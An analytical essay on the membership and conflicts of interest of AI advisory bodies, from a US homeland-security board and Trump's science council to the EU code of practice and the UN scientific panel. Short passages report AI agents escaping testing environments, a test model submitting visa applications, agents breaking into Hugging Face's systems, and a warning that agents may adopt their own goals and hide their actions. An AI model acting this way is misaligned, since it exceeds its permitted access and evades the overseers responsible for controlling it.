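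Suppose a storm cuts off electricity to 100,000 homes, and the power company uses AI to find them. Of these, 90,000 have new meters, and the AI finds 98% of them. The other 10,000, mostly in poorer districts, have old meters, and the AI finds only 68% of them.

| Homes without power | Number | Found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With new meters | 90,000 | 88,200 | 1,800 |
| With old meters | 10,000 | 6,800 | 3,200 |
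| Total | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 |

The system finds 95% of the homes, but a tenth of the homes account for almost two-thirds of the misses, and the people in them may wait days longer for heat or for power to run medical equipment. This one error is both discriminatory and a safety failure. Any engineer could have found it by comparing old meters with new ones, but somebody first had to suspect that the comparison mattered. A lawyer who had handled complaints from those districts after the last storm might have suggested the comparison.

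Including civil-rights leaders can also make a board's advice more legitimate. The Leadership Conference is a coalition of more than 240 organisations, so Wiley could speak for far more people than a single professor could. But the people affected by AI did not elect her, and Mayorkas chose which organisations would speak for them, so a seat is better evidence that an agency listened to a group than that the group agreed to the result.

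Another reason to include civil-rights members is that their bias opposes the developers'. A developer gains if officials believe a short test can rule out discrimination, while a civil-rights organisation has good reason to dispute that. The organisation might exaggerate how common the harm is, but the developer would then have a reason to produce its own figures.

### Objections to the seats

One objection is that such seats are tokens. A majority of the 22 members was 12, so the 13 company chiefs could have won any vote on their own. Hewitt and Wiley could not block a recommendation, and if they lost an argument, the public might never hear about it. The department could still cite their presence and their support for the framework as proof of consensus.

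Supporters can reply that influence on an advisory board does not depend only on votes. Its recommendations are not binding, so a good argument that reaches the secretary may matter more than a majority. Mayorkas did hear the warnings about bias at the first meeting. But this defence works only while the secretary is willing to listen. A published record of votes and dissents would have protected the members better by letting them appeal to Congress and the press when the secretary ignored them.

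People worried about catastrophic risk object instead that time a board spends on biased hiring software leaves less for engineered pathogens or AI systems that escape control. Discrimination is also familiar and well documented, so it could draw attention away from dangers that are less certain but much larger. A civil-rights lawyer may have little to contribute on those dangers.

This board's record gives the complaint little support, although the competition for time is real. The framework recommends that developers look for dangerous capabilities as well as bias, and some measures, such as independent assessment and human involvement in important decisions, help with both. The civil-rights members did not take seats from specialists in catastrophic risk, because the department's notice allowed up to 35 members and Mayorkas could have appointed 13 more. If the board paid too little attention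 to catastrophe, he could have added an independent evaluator or a biosecurity expert.

Civil-rights advocates have a similar complaint. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, writes in *Our Tech, Our Future*, the Leadership Conference's September 2026 essay collection, that discussions of AI are "limited almost exclusively" to competition for profits and global dominance. People who fear a pandemic caused by AI could make much the same complaint. On a board with 13 company chiefs, the two groups may gain more by supporting each other's requests for outside testing than by competing for the remaining seats.

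A third group of critics sees civil-rights organisations as one more interest group, because they raise money, take sides in elections and disagree with conservatives about what counts as discrimination. If they get seats, these critics argue, police unions, churches and small-business associations can ask for seats too, and each administration will choose the groups it likes. Brian Harrell, a former assistant secretary of the department, took roughly this view of its committees in general, telling The Record that most of them "are political in nature" and that the new administration needed "ideological synergies".

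This is partly true, because a Democratic secretary had picked civil-rights groups that were often allied with Democrats. But excluding them would not have made the board neutral, since company chiefs, who also have interests and political allies, would have held 13 of the remaining 20 seats. The government already accepts that representatives are partial, so the sensible test is whether a board's members have different enough interests to check one another.

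Unlike many other groups, civil-rights groups can also point to laws Congress has passed against discrimination, including bans in areas such as employment and housing and the Americans with Disabilities Act. If a member reports that a hiring tool screens out disabled applicants, a court can examine whether the tool breaks these laws. That makes the member's warning easier to check than a general preference for more or less regulation. The political parties still disagree, however, about how far the laws reach.

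An agency could reduce the risk of favouritism by letting outside organisations nominate candidates, or by reserving seats for different points of view before choosing who fills them. A conservative group worried about government surveillance could then serve alongside a civil-rights group worried about the same systems. Both steps would have made it harder to dismiss this board as one party's project, though neither would have stopped a new secretary from disbanding it.

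### What civil-rights groups ask for outside the boards

Since losing their seats, these groups have put their demands directly to companies and legislators. In January 2026 the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights addressed *An Open Letter to Tech Companies* to the executives and board members of US technology companies. The letter accuses the Trump administration of pressing the companies to give up AI safeguards for the sake of speed, and urges them to resist. The coalition has also published its own framework for AI and campaigned on the software landlords use to screen tenants, according to its *Center for Civil Rights and Technology*.

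*Our Tech, Our Future*, the September essay collection by Akinwumi, Burrows and colleagues, continues this approach. It covers jobs, disability, data centres, immigration surveillance, the civil rights of Latinos, and voting. In the opening letter, Alejandra Montoya-Boyer, who runs the Leadership Conference's technology centre, writes that trust "must be earned" and that companies have to prove they deserve it. She also calls civil rights "a catalyst for growth". This appeals to the companies' self-interest, and it will persuade them only where fairness is profitable. An employer loses good workers when a hiring tool rejects qualified disabled applicants, but the company selling the tool may lose nothing if its customers never find out.

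Burrows focuses on those customers. She wants employers to decide what they need from an AI tool before buying it, and to involve their lawyers and workers. They should question the vendor, test the tool on their own data, check that disabled people can use it, and keep monitoring its effects. She expects vendors to reveal few proprietary details, so the employer's own test matters more than the vendor's assurances. This leaves the job of checking the seller to the buyer, which has legal duties of its own. A large employer can do this fairly easily, but a restaurant with twelve staff probably can't and would have to rely on a law or an independent evaluator instead.

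Hewitt's essay explains why state law is critical to holding technology companies accountable and protecting civil rights. The subject suits someone who has served on a federal board that a new administration could end in a day. A state law stays in force when the secretary of homeland security changes, and a company that breaks it can face penalties. Congress could still override it, and civil-rights groups have made preventing that a priority. In 2025 the Leadership Conference led 30 of them, including the NAACP and UnidosUS, in asking the Senate to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Civil Rights Orgs Blast Big Tech's "Get-of-Jail-Free" Card*.

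Anthropic opposed the same proposal, which briefly put a frontier developer on the same side as its potential critics, but their interests in preemption are not identical. Anthropic's 2026 draft bill spared state civil-rights laws but not state disclosure rules. Civil-rights groups could have lost something even under that bill, because people who suspect a model of discriminating may need a developer's disclosures or test results to prove it. In August 2026 advocates were again warning that federal policy could make it harder for states to regulate discriminatory AI, according to *Civil Rights Groups Warn AI Could Become the Next Front* (Brown, 2026).

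## The White House science council and AI task force of 2026

On March 25, 2026, about a year after the Homeland Security board ended, President Trump named 13 people from outside government to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. None of them represented a civil-rights organisation. In October he added the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of government officials named after his preferred term for AI.

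### The 13 members

Seven of the 13 people appointed to the council have led or co-founded large technology companies: Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Lisa Su (AMD), Michael Dell (Dell Technologies), Sergey Brin (Google), and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz (both Oracle). Marc Andreessen and Fred Ehrsam are investors, Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear-energy start-ups, David Friedberg runs a firm that invests in farming and biotechnology, and John Martinis is a physicist. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* lists them and the co-chairs, David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office.

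Trump left Sam Altman and Elon Musk off the council, as Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*. He also left off Dario Amodei. Google and Meta were the only frontier developers with one of their own leaders on the council, so it had nobody from Anthropic, the company that campaigns hardest for safety rules.

Martinis, a Nobel laureate in physics, is the only university researcher. The counts below come from Scientific American's *Trump’s new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* and exclude the chairs.

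| Council | Members | University researchers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's first term | 13 | 7 | 54% |
| Biden | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Trump's second term, March 2026 | 13 | 1 | 8% |

At least nine of the new members are billionaires, and two are women. Biden's council had 30 members, including its chairs, of whom 14 were women and 20 belonged to the National Academies, according to *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026). On the new council, Brin, Huang and Su belong to one of those academies, the National Academy of Engineering.

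Earlier presidents also appointed people from industry, but usually heads of research or chief technology officers. *White House Announces PCAST Members* (Taylor, 2026) notes that only two of the 15 members of Trump's first council were chief executives. A head of research often knows the technology in more detail than the chief executive does, and usually owns much less of the company.

### What the members stand to gain

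R&D World tallied the members' financial interests in AI:

| Link to AI | Members | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lead, led or co-founded a company that sells AI or the computing behind it, or earns money from using it | Brin, Catz, Dell, Ellison, Huang, Su, Zuckerberg | Huang's Nvidia had $216 billion in annual revenue, nearly 90% of it from data centres and AI |
| Invest in AI companies | Andreessen, Ehrsam | Andreessen's firm has stakes in OpenAI, Mistral and xAI |
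| Sell or develop energy that data centres need | DeWitte, Mumgaard | DeWitte's Oklo has a 1.2-gigawatt nuclear deal with Meta |
| Less direct | Friedberg, Martinis | Martinis co-founded a quantum computing company |

Eleven of the 13 therefore gain when companies build more AI. Some also do business with each other. Zuckerberg's company has agreed to buy power from DeWitte's. Ellison and Catz are both executives at Oracle, which has a partnership worth more than $300 billion with OpenAI. Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI.

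Bloomberg estimated Huang's wealth at $137 billion in March. Nearly all of it is in Nvidia shares, so advice that raised the share price by 1% would make him more than $1 billion richer. By comparison, members of Axon's first ethics board earned at most $15,000 a year.

The members disagree on some issues. Huang and Su sell competing chips, and a cloud company that is short of chips might welcome export limits that both of them would oppose. But nearly all the members have a reason to oppose the government slowing AI down. By Krishna and Morgan's reasoning, the president would learn little more about that question from eleven of them than from the least biased one.

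### Ethics rules and waivers

Presidents' science advisers have usually served as special government employees, so the criminal law on conflicts of interest applies to them. It bars them from working on a "particular matter" that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their employer's. A limit on exports of AI chips is a particular matter because it concerns one industry. Advice to spend more on science is too broad to count, as is much of what such a council recommends.

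Members can still take part in some particular matters. A standing exemption lets advisory committee members discuss a rule that affects a whole class of companies, such as all chip makers, if their conflict comes only from their job. It does not cover shares, so it is of little use to a founder. The official who appoints a member can grant a waiver for shares after certifying that the government's need for that person outweighs the potential conflict. This test allows a very large stake if the official thinks the member is valuable enough.

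The public can ask for copies of the waivers, but advisory committee members normally file their financial disclosures confidentially. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs*, Andreessen also sits on the Pentagon's Defense Policy Board, and his disclosure for that board is sealed although his firm has billions of dollars at stake in decisions the board helps to shape.

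The White House had already waived conflict-of-interest rules for Sacks in 2025, when he was its adviser on AI and crypto. It reasoned that his remaining interests were too small to affect his work. Critics doubted this. Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) counts 449 AI investments in his disclosures, after he and his firm had sold more than $200 million in crypto.

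If the White House instead classed the members as industry representatives, only the balance requirement would offset their interests, and the council's membership does not appear to meet that requirement.

### Builders as advisers

The White House calls the members the country's "foremost luminaries in science and technology". Kratsios said they would focus on what new technologies mean for American workers and on keeping the United States in the lead. Sacks wanted advice that would ensure America "leads—and wins" in AI.

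People who build things are a sensible choice for the second of Kratsios's aims. They can help the president judge how fast the country can add data centres, because they have figures that no university has. Huang knows how many chips Nvidia can supply, Dell knows how many servers customers have ordered, and DeWitte knows when his reactors might deliver power. Laura Greene, a physicist who served on Biden's council, called Martinis and Su "outstanding". Staff at a federally funded research centre have traditionally prepared most of the council's reports, so the members do not have to write them alone.

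Jennifer Jones of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, objected that the members lack scientific credentials and have conflicts of interest. She said nearly all of them have "a direct financial stake" in the policies they will advise on. Google, Meta and Nvidia had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration. The published tally supports her objection about financial interests, though her criticism of the members' credentials is too harsh on Martinis and the three academy members.

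The council is weakest on American workers, the subject the White House chose for it. Andreessen has said that large companies are overstaffed and use AI as an excuse for layoffs they would make anyway. He may be right, but he profits if the public stops blaming AI for layoffs. The council has no labour economist or union official who could test his claim.

The White House could fix this without removing anyone, because the council can have up to 24 members. Even if all 11 open seats went to university researchers, they would hold only half the seats, a smaller share than on Trump's first council. A few well-chosen critics might improve the advice more than many academics who depend on the same companies for research money.

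### Eric Schmidt's commission

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, had similar conflicts of interest. Its chair, Eric Schmidt, was a former chief executive of Google and still a large shareholder. Its 15 members included Catz and executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

At first, the commission met in private and withheld its records. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, sued. In December 2019 a federal judge in Washington, Trevor McFadden, ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act and had to answer requests for records. In June 2020 he ruled that it was also an advisory committee, so it had to open its meetings and publish its papers. The commission began holding public meetings that summer.

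In its final report in 2021, the commission urged the government to double spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026. Some of that money would have gone to the members' companies for computing, and some to universities. Representative Valerie Foushee (2026) and other members of Congress cited the target in February 2026 when they argued against cuts to research. People without shares in those companies later adopted the recommendation, which is modest evidence that it had merit. The rulings came too late to open the commission's early meetings, but they let outsiders follow the rest of its work.

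### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the task force on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, with three vice chairs:

| Official | Government post | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Corporate lawyer; head of the Securities and Exchange Commission; board chair of the investment firm Apollo |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission | Mostly government legal work |
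| Emil Michael | Pentagon technology chief | Chief business officer of Uber |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz |

Kupor used to work at the firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, whose founders also help to fund the super PAC network Leading the Future. Andreessen, a member of the science council, therefore has a former colleague among the task force's leaders, though Kupor's past job does not show that he favours the firm.

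The task force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It has no budget and no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public-interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). That list is broader than the council's membership, but outreach is a weaker form of involvement than a seat, because officials decide whom to contact and a group they leave out may never learn what the others told them.

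The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). By the end of that period, on February 12, 2027, it is supposed to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government should do about them. It also aims to prevent overregulation, according to AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

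Its leaders have taken a firm tone with the companies, warning after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Michael is building a system for AI companies to alert the government early to breaches and other problems. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The group has no legal powers of its own, so it would have to rely on its members' agencies to punish a company that ignored the warning.

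### The White House accord

On September 29, a few days before announcing the task force, Trump signed a one-page safety accord with six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. Zuckerberg described several layers of checks: internal risk reviews, then outside auditors, and finally boards of directors that would independently review the auditors' reports (The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026)).

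Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it set no penalties and, at first, no dates. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Zachary Basu (2026) summed up the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on a schedule. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls, including ones to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor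 model safety’*.

The dates would let a company hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to check, and the company would write those standards itself. Because it would also choose and pay the auditor, the auditor would have the same reason to be lenient as the evaluators in Anthropic's leaked bill. The board review is only as independent as the board, and at Meta, Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes that elect the directors.

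Still, the dates make the promises easier to check. By New Year's Day, outsiders can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be informative. The accord would be much more credible if the companies also published the auditors' findings.

Signing it is weak evidence of any company's motives, because the signatories gave up almost nothing. Anthropic had publicly asked for much stricter rules in November.

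### The risk report and the cancelled meeting

At its first meeting, the task force asked the science council for a report on AI risk. The report is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

None of the 13 original members is a biologist, which the evolutionary biologist Vaughan Cooper criticised in March. Friedberg, who heads a company that genetically modifies crops, comes closest. The council would need outside experts to judge whether an AI model could help someone make a pathogen.

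Some council members would have a conflict of interest when advising on accountability. Brin, Zuckerberg and Huang would be advising on how to hold their own companies to account. Andreessen's firm has invested in OpenAI and in xAI, now part of SpaceX, and Google owns a stake in Anthropic. For each of the accord's six signatories, therefore, at least one council member has a financial interest in that company.

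The council was due to meet on November 6 to advise the task force. The administration cancelled the meeting three days after Democrats won the midterm elections and one day after a sharp fall in technology shares. Sunil (2026) reported in *Trump administration cancels tech panel meeting including Nvidia, Meta CEOs* that the Energy Department's website briefly gave November 13 as the new date before the department withdrew it by email.

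The White House gave no reason for cancelling the panel. Rowe (2026), in *White House cancels tech panel including Zuckerberg and Huang*, linked the cancellation to the election, in which voters had shown hostility to AI. A public meeting of technology billionaires would have looked bad that week, but the timing may have been a coincidence.

Trump re-established the council in January 2025 but named no members for 14 months, and Foushee complained in a letter that it had no recent public record of members or progress. If the council does not meet before February, the task force may get its risk report from staff and a few members, with little public discussion.

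Democrats in Congress want to question AI executives directly, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas said they should testify under oath. Unlike the council's meetings, a hearing would put the executives in front of people who disagree with them, and they would risk perjury charges if they lied.

### Officials and informal access

A task force of officials reduces one kind of conflict of interest. Clayton and the vice chairs hold posts that require Senate confirmation, so they must disclose their finances publicly and sell conflicting assets, stay out of decisions that affect those assets, or get a waiver. None of them runs a company that the task force's advice would affect, and they answer to an elected president.

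They still need information about frontier models, and most of it comes from the companies. Huang has described how easily he can supply it. On Joe Rogan's podcast, he recalled Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick telling him to call whenever he needed the president or the administration. Huang said he had called and that they were "always available". A civil-rights lawyer who wanted to correct something Huang said in such a call would first have to learn that the call had taken place.

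The Federal Advisory Committee Act does not apply to the task force because all its members are officials, so the group does not have to open its meetings or publish minutes. If the task force wanted a panel of outside advisers, Clayton could set one up in his own intelligence office and exempt it from the act as well.

A lawsuit like the one against Schmidt's commission would also be harder to win. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), a federal appeals court held that a presidential task force made up mainly of senior officials was not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, because it had no substantial authority independent of the president. The Super Intelligence Force has no legal powers, so its files may be protected from requests under the Act. Outsiders can still request the Federal Trade Commission's or the Pentagon's own records of its work.

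Officials can also have conflicting duties even if they own no shares. Ferguson's commission is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. He is meant to cooperate with the two companies on the task force while deciding whether to act against them. A company might be slower to tell an official about a problem if he could use it in a case against the company, or it might make a voluntary commitment in the hope of gentler treatment.

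The government has some technical experts of its own at a testing centre in the Commerce Department. In November, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (PBS News, 2026), an Associated Press report, stated that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. These experts are among the few people in government who could contradict a developer about its own model. If they become afraid of contradicting the White House, the task force will depend even more on what the companies tell it.

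On balance, the task force removes most of the members' personal stakes, but it leaves the companies' influence largely in place and makes that influence harder to see. Asking the science council for the risk report also brings the personal stakes back. Without a new law, the group's leaders could publish a list of every outside meeting, with the date, participants and subject. The list would show whether the promised outreach to public-interest and religious groups went beyond a few calls.

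### What business users want

Companies that buy AI have also complained that Washington listens mainly to AI vendors. On November 19, FedEx, GE Aerospace, General Motors, JPMorgan Chase, Pfizer, John Deere and United Airlines launched America's AI Deployer Council. In an open letter, they said corporate America had "so far been left out of the conversation" on AI policy (Mills, 2026, *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy*).

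John Bailey, an adviser to the group, gave two examples. AI companies have to report incidents to regulators but not to the businesses that use their models, even though those businesses must manage the consequences. And if the government suddenly shut down a model over a safety problem, companies that had built it into critical systems could face new dangers.

Officials who hear only from developers could overlook problems that affect the businesses using their models. For example, an airline might use a model to reassign crews after storms. If the developer finds that the model sometimes ignores limits on pilots' working hours, the airline needs to know that day, but the developer may prefer to fix the fault quietly. If officials switch the model off during a storm, the airline could have thousands of stranded passengers and no quick replacement for the model.

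Users and developers have opposing interests on incident reports, so giving users a seat would help officials check what developers say. Their interests partly align on shutdowns, because both lose money when a model goes offline. The users' warning is still worth hearing, but officials should ask whether it justifies a backup plan or leaving a dangerous model running.

These companies also cannot speak for everyone their systems affect. JPMorgan would want to know if a model it used to assess loans had a fault, but it might be less keen on a rule that let rejected applicants see how the model had evaluated them. The bank and the developer could easily both oppose such a rule, against the applicants' interests.

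## Bodies led by independent experts: the EU code of practice and the UN scientific panel

Officials can put independent experts in charge and let AI companies give evidence, because they cannot count on those companies or their business customers to represent people such as rejected loan applicants. The European Union did this when it wrote its code of practice for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The United Nations created a scientific panel with a similar aim in August 2025, but gave some seats to company employees.

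### Who wrote the EU code

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. It places duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, and extra duties on those whose models pose "systemic" risks. The Act sets out these duties in broad terms, so it provides for a voluntary code that explains how companies can meet them.

The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-up* (2024) invited model developers, companies that build on their models, other industry groups, civil society, copyright holders, academics and independent experts to take part in drawing up the code. About 1,000 participants joined, but only the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs of the four working groups wrote the text. The AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, chose them for qualities that included independence and "absence of financial interests",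 according to its *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards.

The ban on financial interests applied only to the authors, so companies could still try to persuade them. Besides the working groups, the European Commission held separate "Provider Workshops" for developers.

These workshops made sense because developers were the only participants who would have to follow the code, and they knew how their own tests worked. But the workshops also gave developers much more time with the code's authors than other participants had. If a two-hour meeting is shared equally, each person in a group of 250 can speak for about 29 seconds, while each company in a group of 15 gets eight minutes.

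### Complaints from both sides

In April 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence, published an investigation based on interviews and lobbying papers. Euronews (2025) reported that they concluded technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages" and weakened the rules on advanced AI. According to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*, developers had their own workshops, while civil-society participants could often respond only with emoji.

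The complaint about access is well supported, since the Commission itself listed the workshops. Separate meetings also lose the benefit of rebuttal that Krishna and Morgan describe. If a developer tells the chairs that a test would take six months, an independent evaluator who could do it in six weeks is not there to object. Publishing the companies' submissions, or inviting a few critics to each workshop, would have reduced this problem and kept the technical detail.

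Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) say in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that access became more unequal towards the end. They wrote on June 30, less than two weeks before the code was published, that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access. Late access is especially valuable because other participants have little time to notice a change and respond.

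The campaigners also objected to the Commission's choice of consultancies to support the drafting. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the campaigners were taking a complaint about the firms' conflicts of interest to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions. Whether or not the complaint is justified, vetting only the people who write the text leaves a gap, because those who organise meetings and sort comments can also influence it.

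Many companies thought the code asked for too much. In a confidential paper on the second draft, Meta called it "regulatory overreach" and a threat to AI innovation in the EU, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The US government sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. Technology businesses also pressed the Commission to delay enforcing the Act, but it refused, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

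The drafts are better evidence of whether the code was balanced than the complaints from both sides, because each side had a reason to complain whatever the text contained.

### The place of fundamental rights

The drafters had to decide which systemic risks every developer of the most capable models must assess. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights along with public health, safety, public security and society as a whole. Discrimination moved around as the drafts changed:

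| Version | Treatment of discrimination and other risks to rights |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Large-scale discrimination is on the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Large-scale illegal discrimination is on the main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Discrimination moves to a second list of risks for possible consideration |
| Final code, July 2025 | Developers must consider risks to fundamental rights, but these are not among the four risks they must always assess |

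The four risks that developers must always assess are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

Suppose thousands of employers use a model that ranks job applications lower when they mention a disability. The first two drafts of the code would have required the developer to assess this kind of discrimination, but the third made that largely optional. Under the final code, the developer must treat the risk from biological weapons as systemic, but for discrimination it only has to consider whether the risk is systemic and may conclude that it is not.

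The third draft fits the campaigners' claim that companies weakened the rules, but the change could have had another cause. Discrimination often depends on how a customer uses a model, and the AI Act has separate rules for hiring systems. A drafter with no stake in any company could have decided that the code should concentrate on dangers those rules would not cover. However, a fault in one widely used model can affect applicants to thousands of employers at once, and the developer is better placed to find it than any of those employers.

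Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act objected to the third draft, and the final version restored part of what that draft had removed. Brando Benifei, one of those lawmakers, said that the code had secured provisions on fundamental rights but that developers had won concessions, according to IAPP. His description fits the risk list. Publishing the drafts was also useful, since nobody could have objected to the demotion without seeing two versions.

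### Signatures and fines

The final code came out on July 10, 2025, about two months late. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged it an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission says signing reduces a company's paperwork and gives it more legal certainty.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed the code (EPR, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*), as did Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral. Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code went beyond the Act.

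Signing the EU code of practice is better evidence of a company's intentions than supporting the Homeland Security framework was, because the AI Act, which the code is based on, is binding. It is still weak evidence, because a company that refuses to sign must obey the Act anyway and show its compliance in another way.

The AI Office promised that in the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. According to the European Commission, its power to impose fines began on August 2, 2026, but companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $65 billion, which Anthropic was on course to reach in August 2026, the maximum would be $1.95 billion. California's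 SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

The code therefore matters more in 2026 than its voluntary status suggests. The signatories also have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. This gives the companies a continuing role in interpreting the text after most of the other 1,000 participants have stopped being involved.

### How the UN chose its panel

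The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 to review research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel cannot make rules, and its mandate excludes military AI. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members serving three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are not eligible.

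An open call for the UN scientific panel drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The UN's technology office, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40, about one applicant in 65, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

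Most members of the UN scientific panel are academics, but the United Nations' *Panel Members* lists five who work for large companies that develop or sell AI: Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Maximilian Nickel (Meta), Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft), Silvio Savarese (Salesforce) and Andrei Neznamov (the Russian bank Sberbank). Others founded smaller AI companies. The five make up 12.5% of the panel, whereas company chiefs made up 59% of the Homeland Security board.

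No member of the UN panel is listed as working for a civil-rights organisation or a trade union, but Ressa campaigns for press freedom and human rights, and Sonia Livingstone is an expert on children's rights. The panel has members from Ethiopia, Uganda, Cabo Verde and many other countries that were not represented on the company boards or US councils.

A panel that is independent of companies like Google may not be independent of governments, and governments were also suspicious of each other's influence. A US representative objected to "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*.

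### Disclosure without publication

Candidates had to disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution calls for donations to the panel to be public, but it does not require the UN to publish these disclosures. Outsiders can therefore see who funds the panel's meetings without being able to check who else pays its members.

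The resolution also doesn't specify when a member should stay out of a discussion. Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to work out the panel's rules themselves. Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says governments left the resolution vague because they could not agree on details.

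Other international bodies go further. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) compares three of them. The European Medicines Agency publishes a searchable database of its experts' interests. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them.

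Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations of interest and set up a committee with rules on recusal. They stress that the missing declarations are not evidence of capture. Publication would mainly help readers judge particular findings, for example by showing whether a passage on open models came from a group whose members' employers release such models.

### The panel's first reports

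The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report in July, three months after its first meeting. It found that companies design most of the methods used to evaluate the safety of their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data developers choose to share. Without rigorous independent testing, "assurance of safety largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel, whose members included employees of Google, Meta and Microsoft, endorsed that finding by broad consensus, though no member had to agree with every point.

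Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel relied on the kind of evidence it had criticised, including benchmark scores and estimates of how fast AI agents are improving. The criticism is partly fair, since the panel did not explain how it had corrected for developers' influence on the evidence. But some of that evidence came from outside the companies, including from the non-profit evaluator METR.

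They also argued that the panel gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk more attention than the inequalities that existing AI systems cause, and that these priorities matched the research interests of some of its most prominent members. The report does discuss discrimination, deepfake abuse and dangerous mistranslations of medical advice in languages such as Tigrinya. The objection is mainly that the panel never explained how it ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether it chose its priorities deliberately or out of habit.

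On September 21 the panel released its first short brief, about an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The panel concluded that stopping the incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control such agents. The United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026 Incident* (2026) reports that the panel also warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide their actions.

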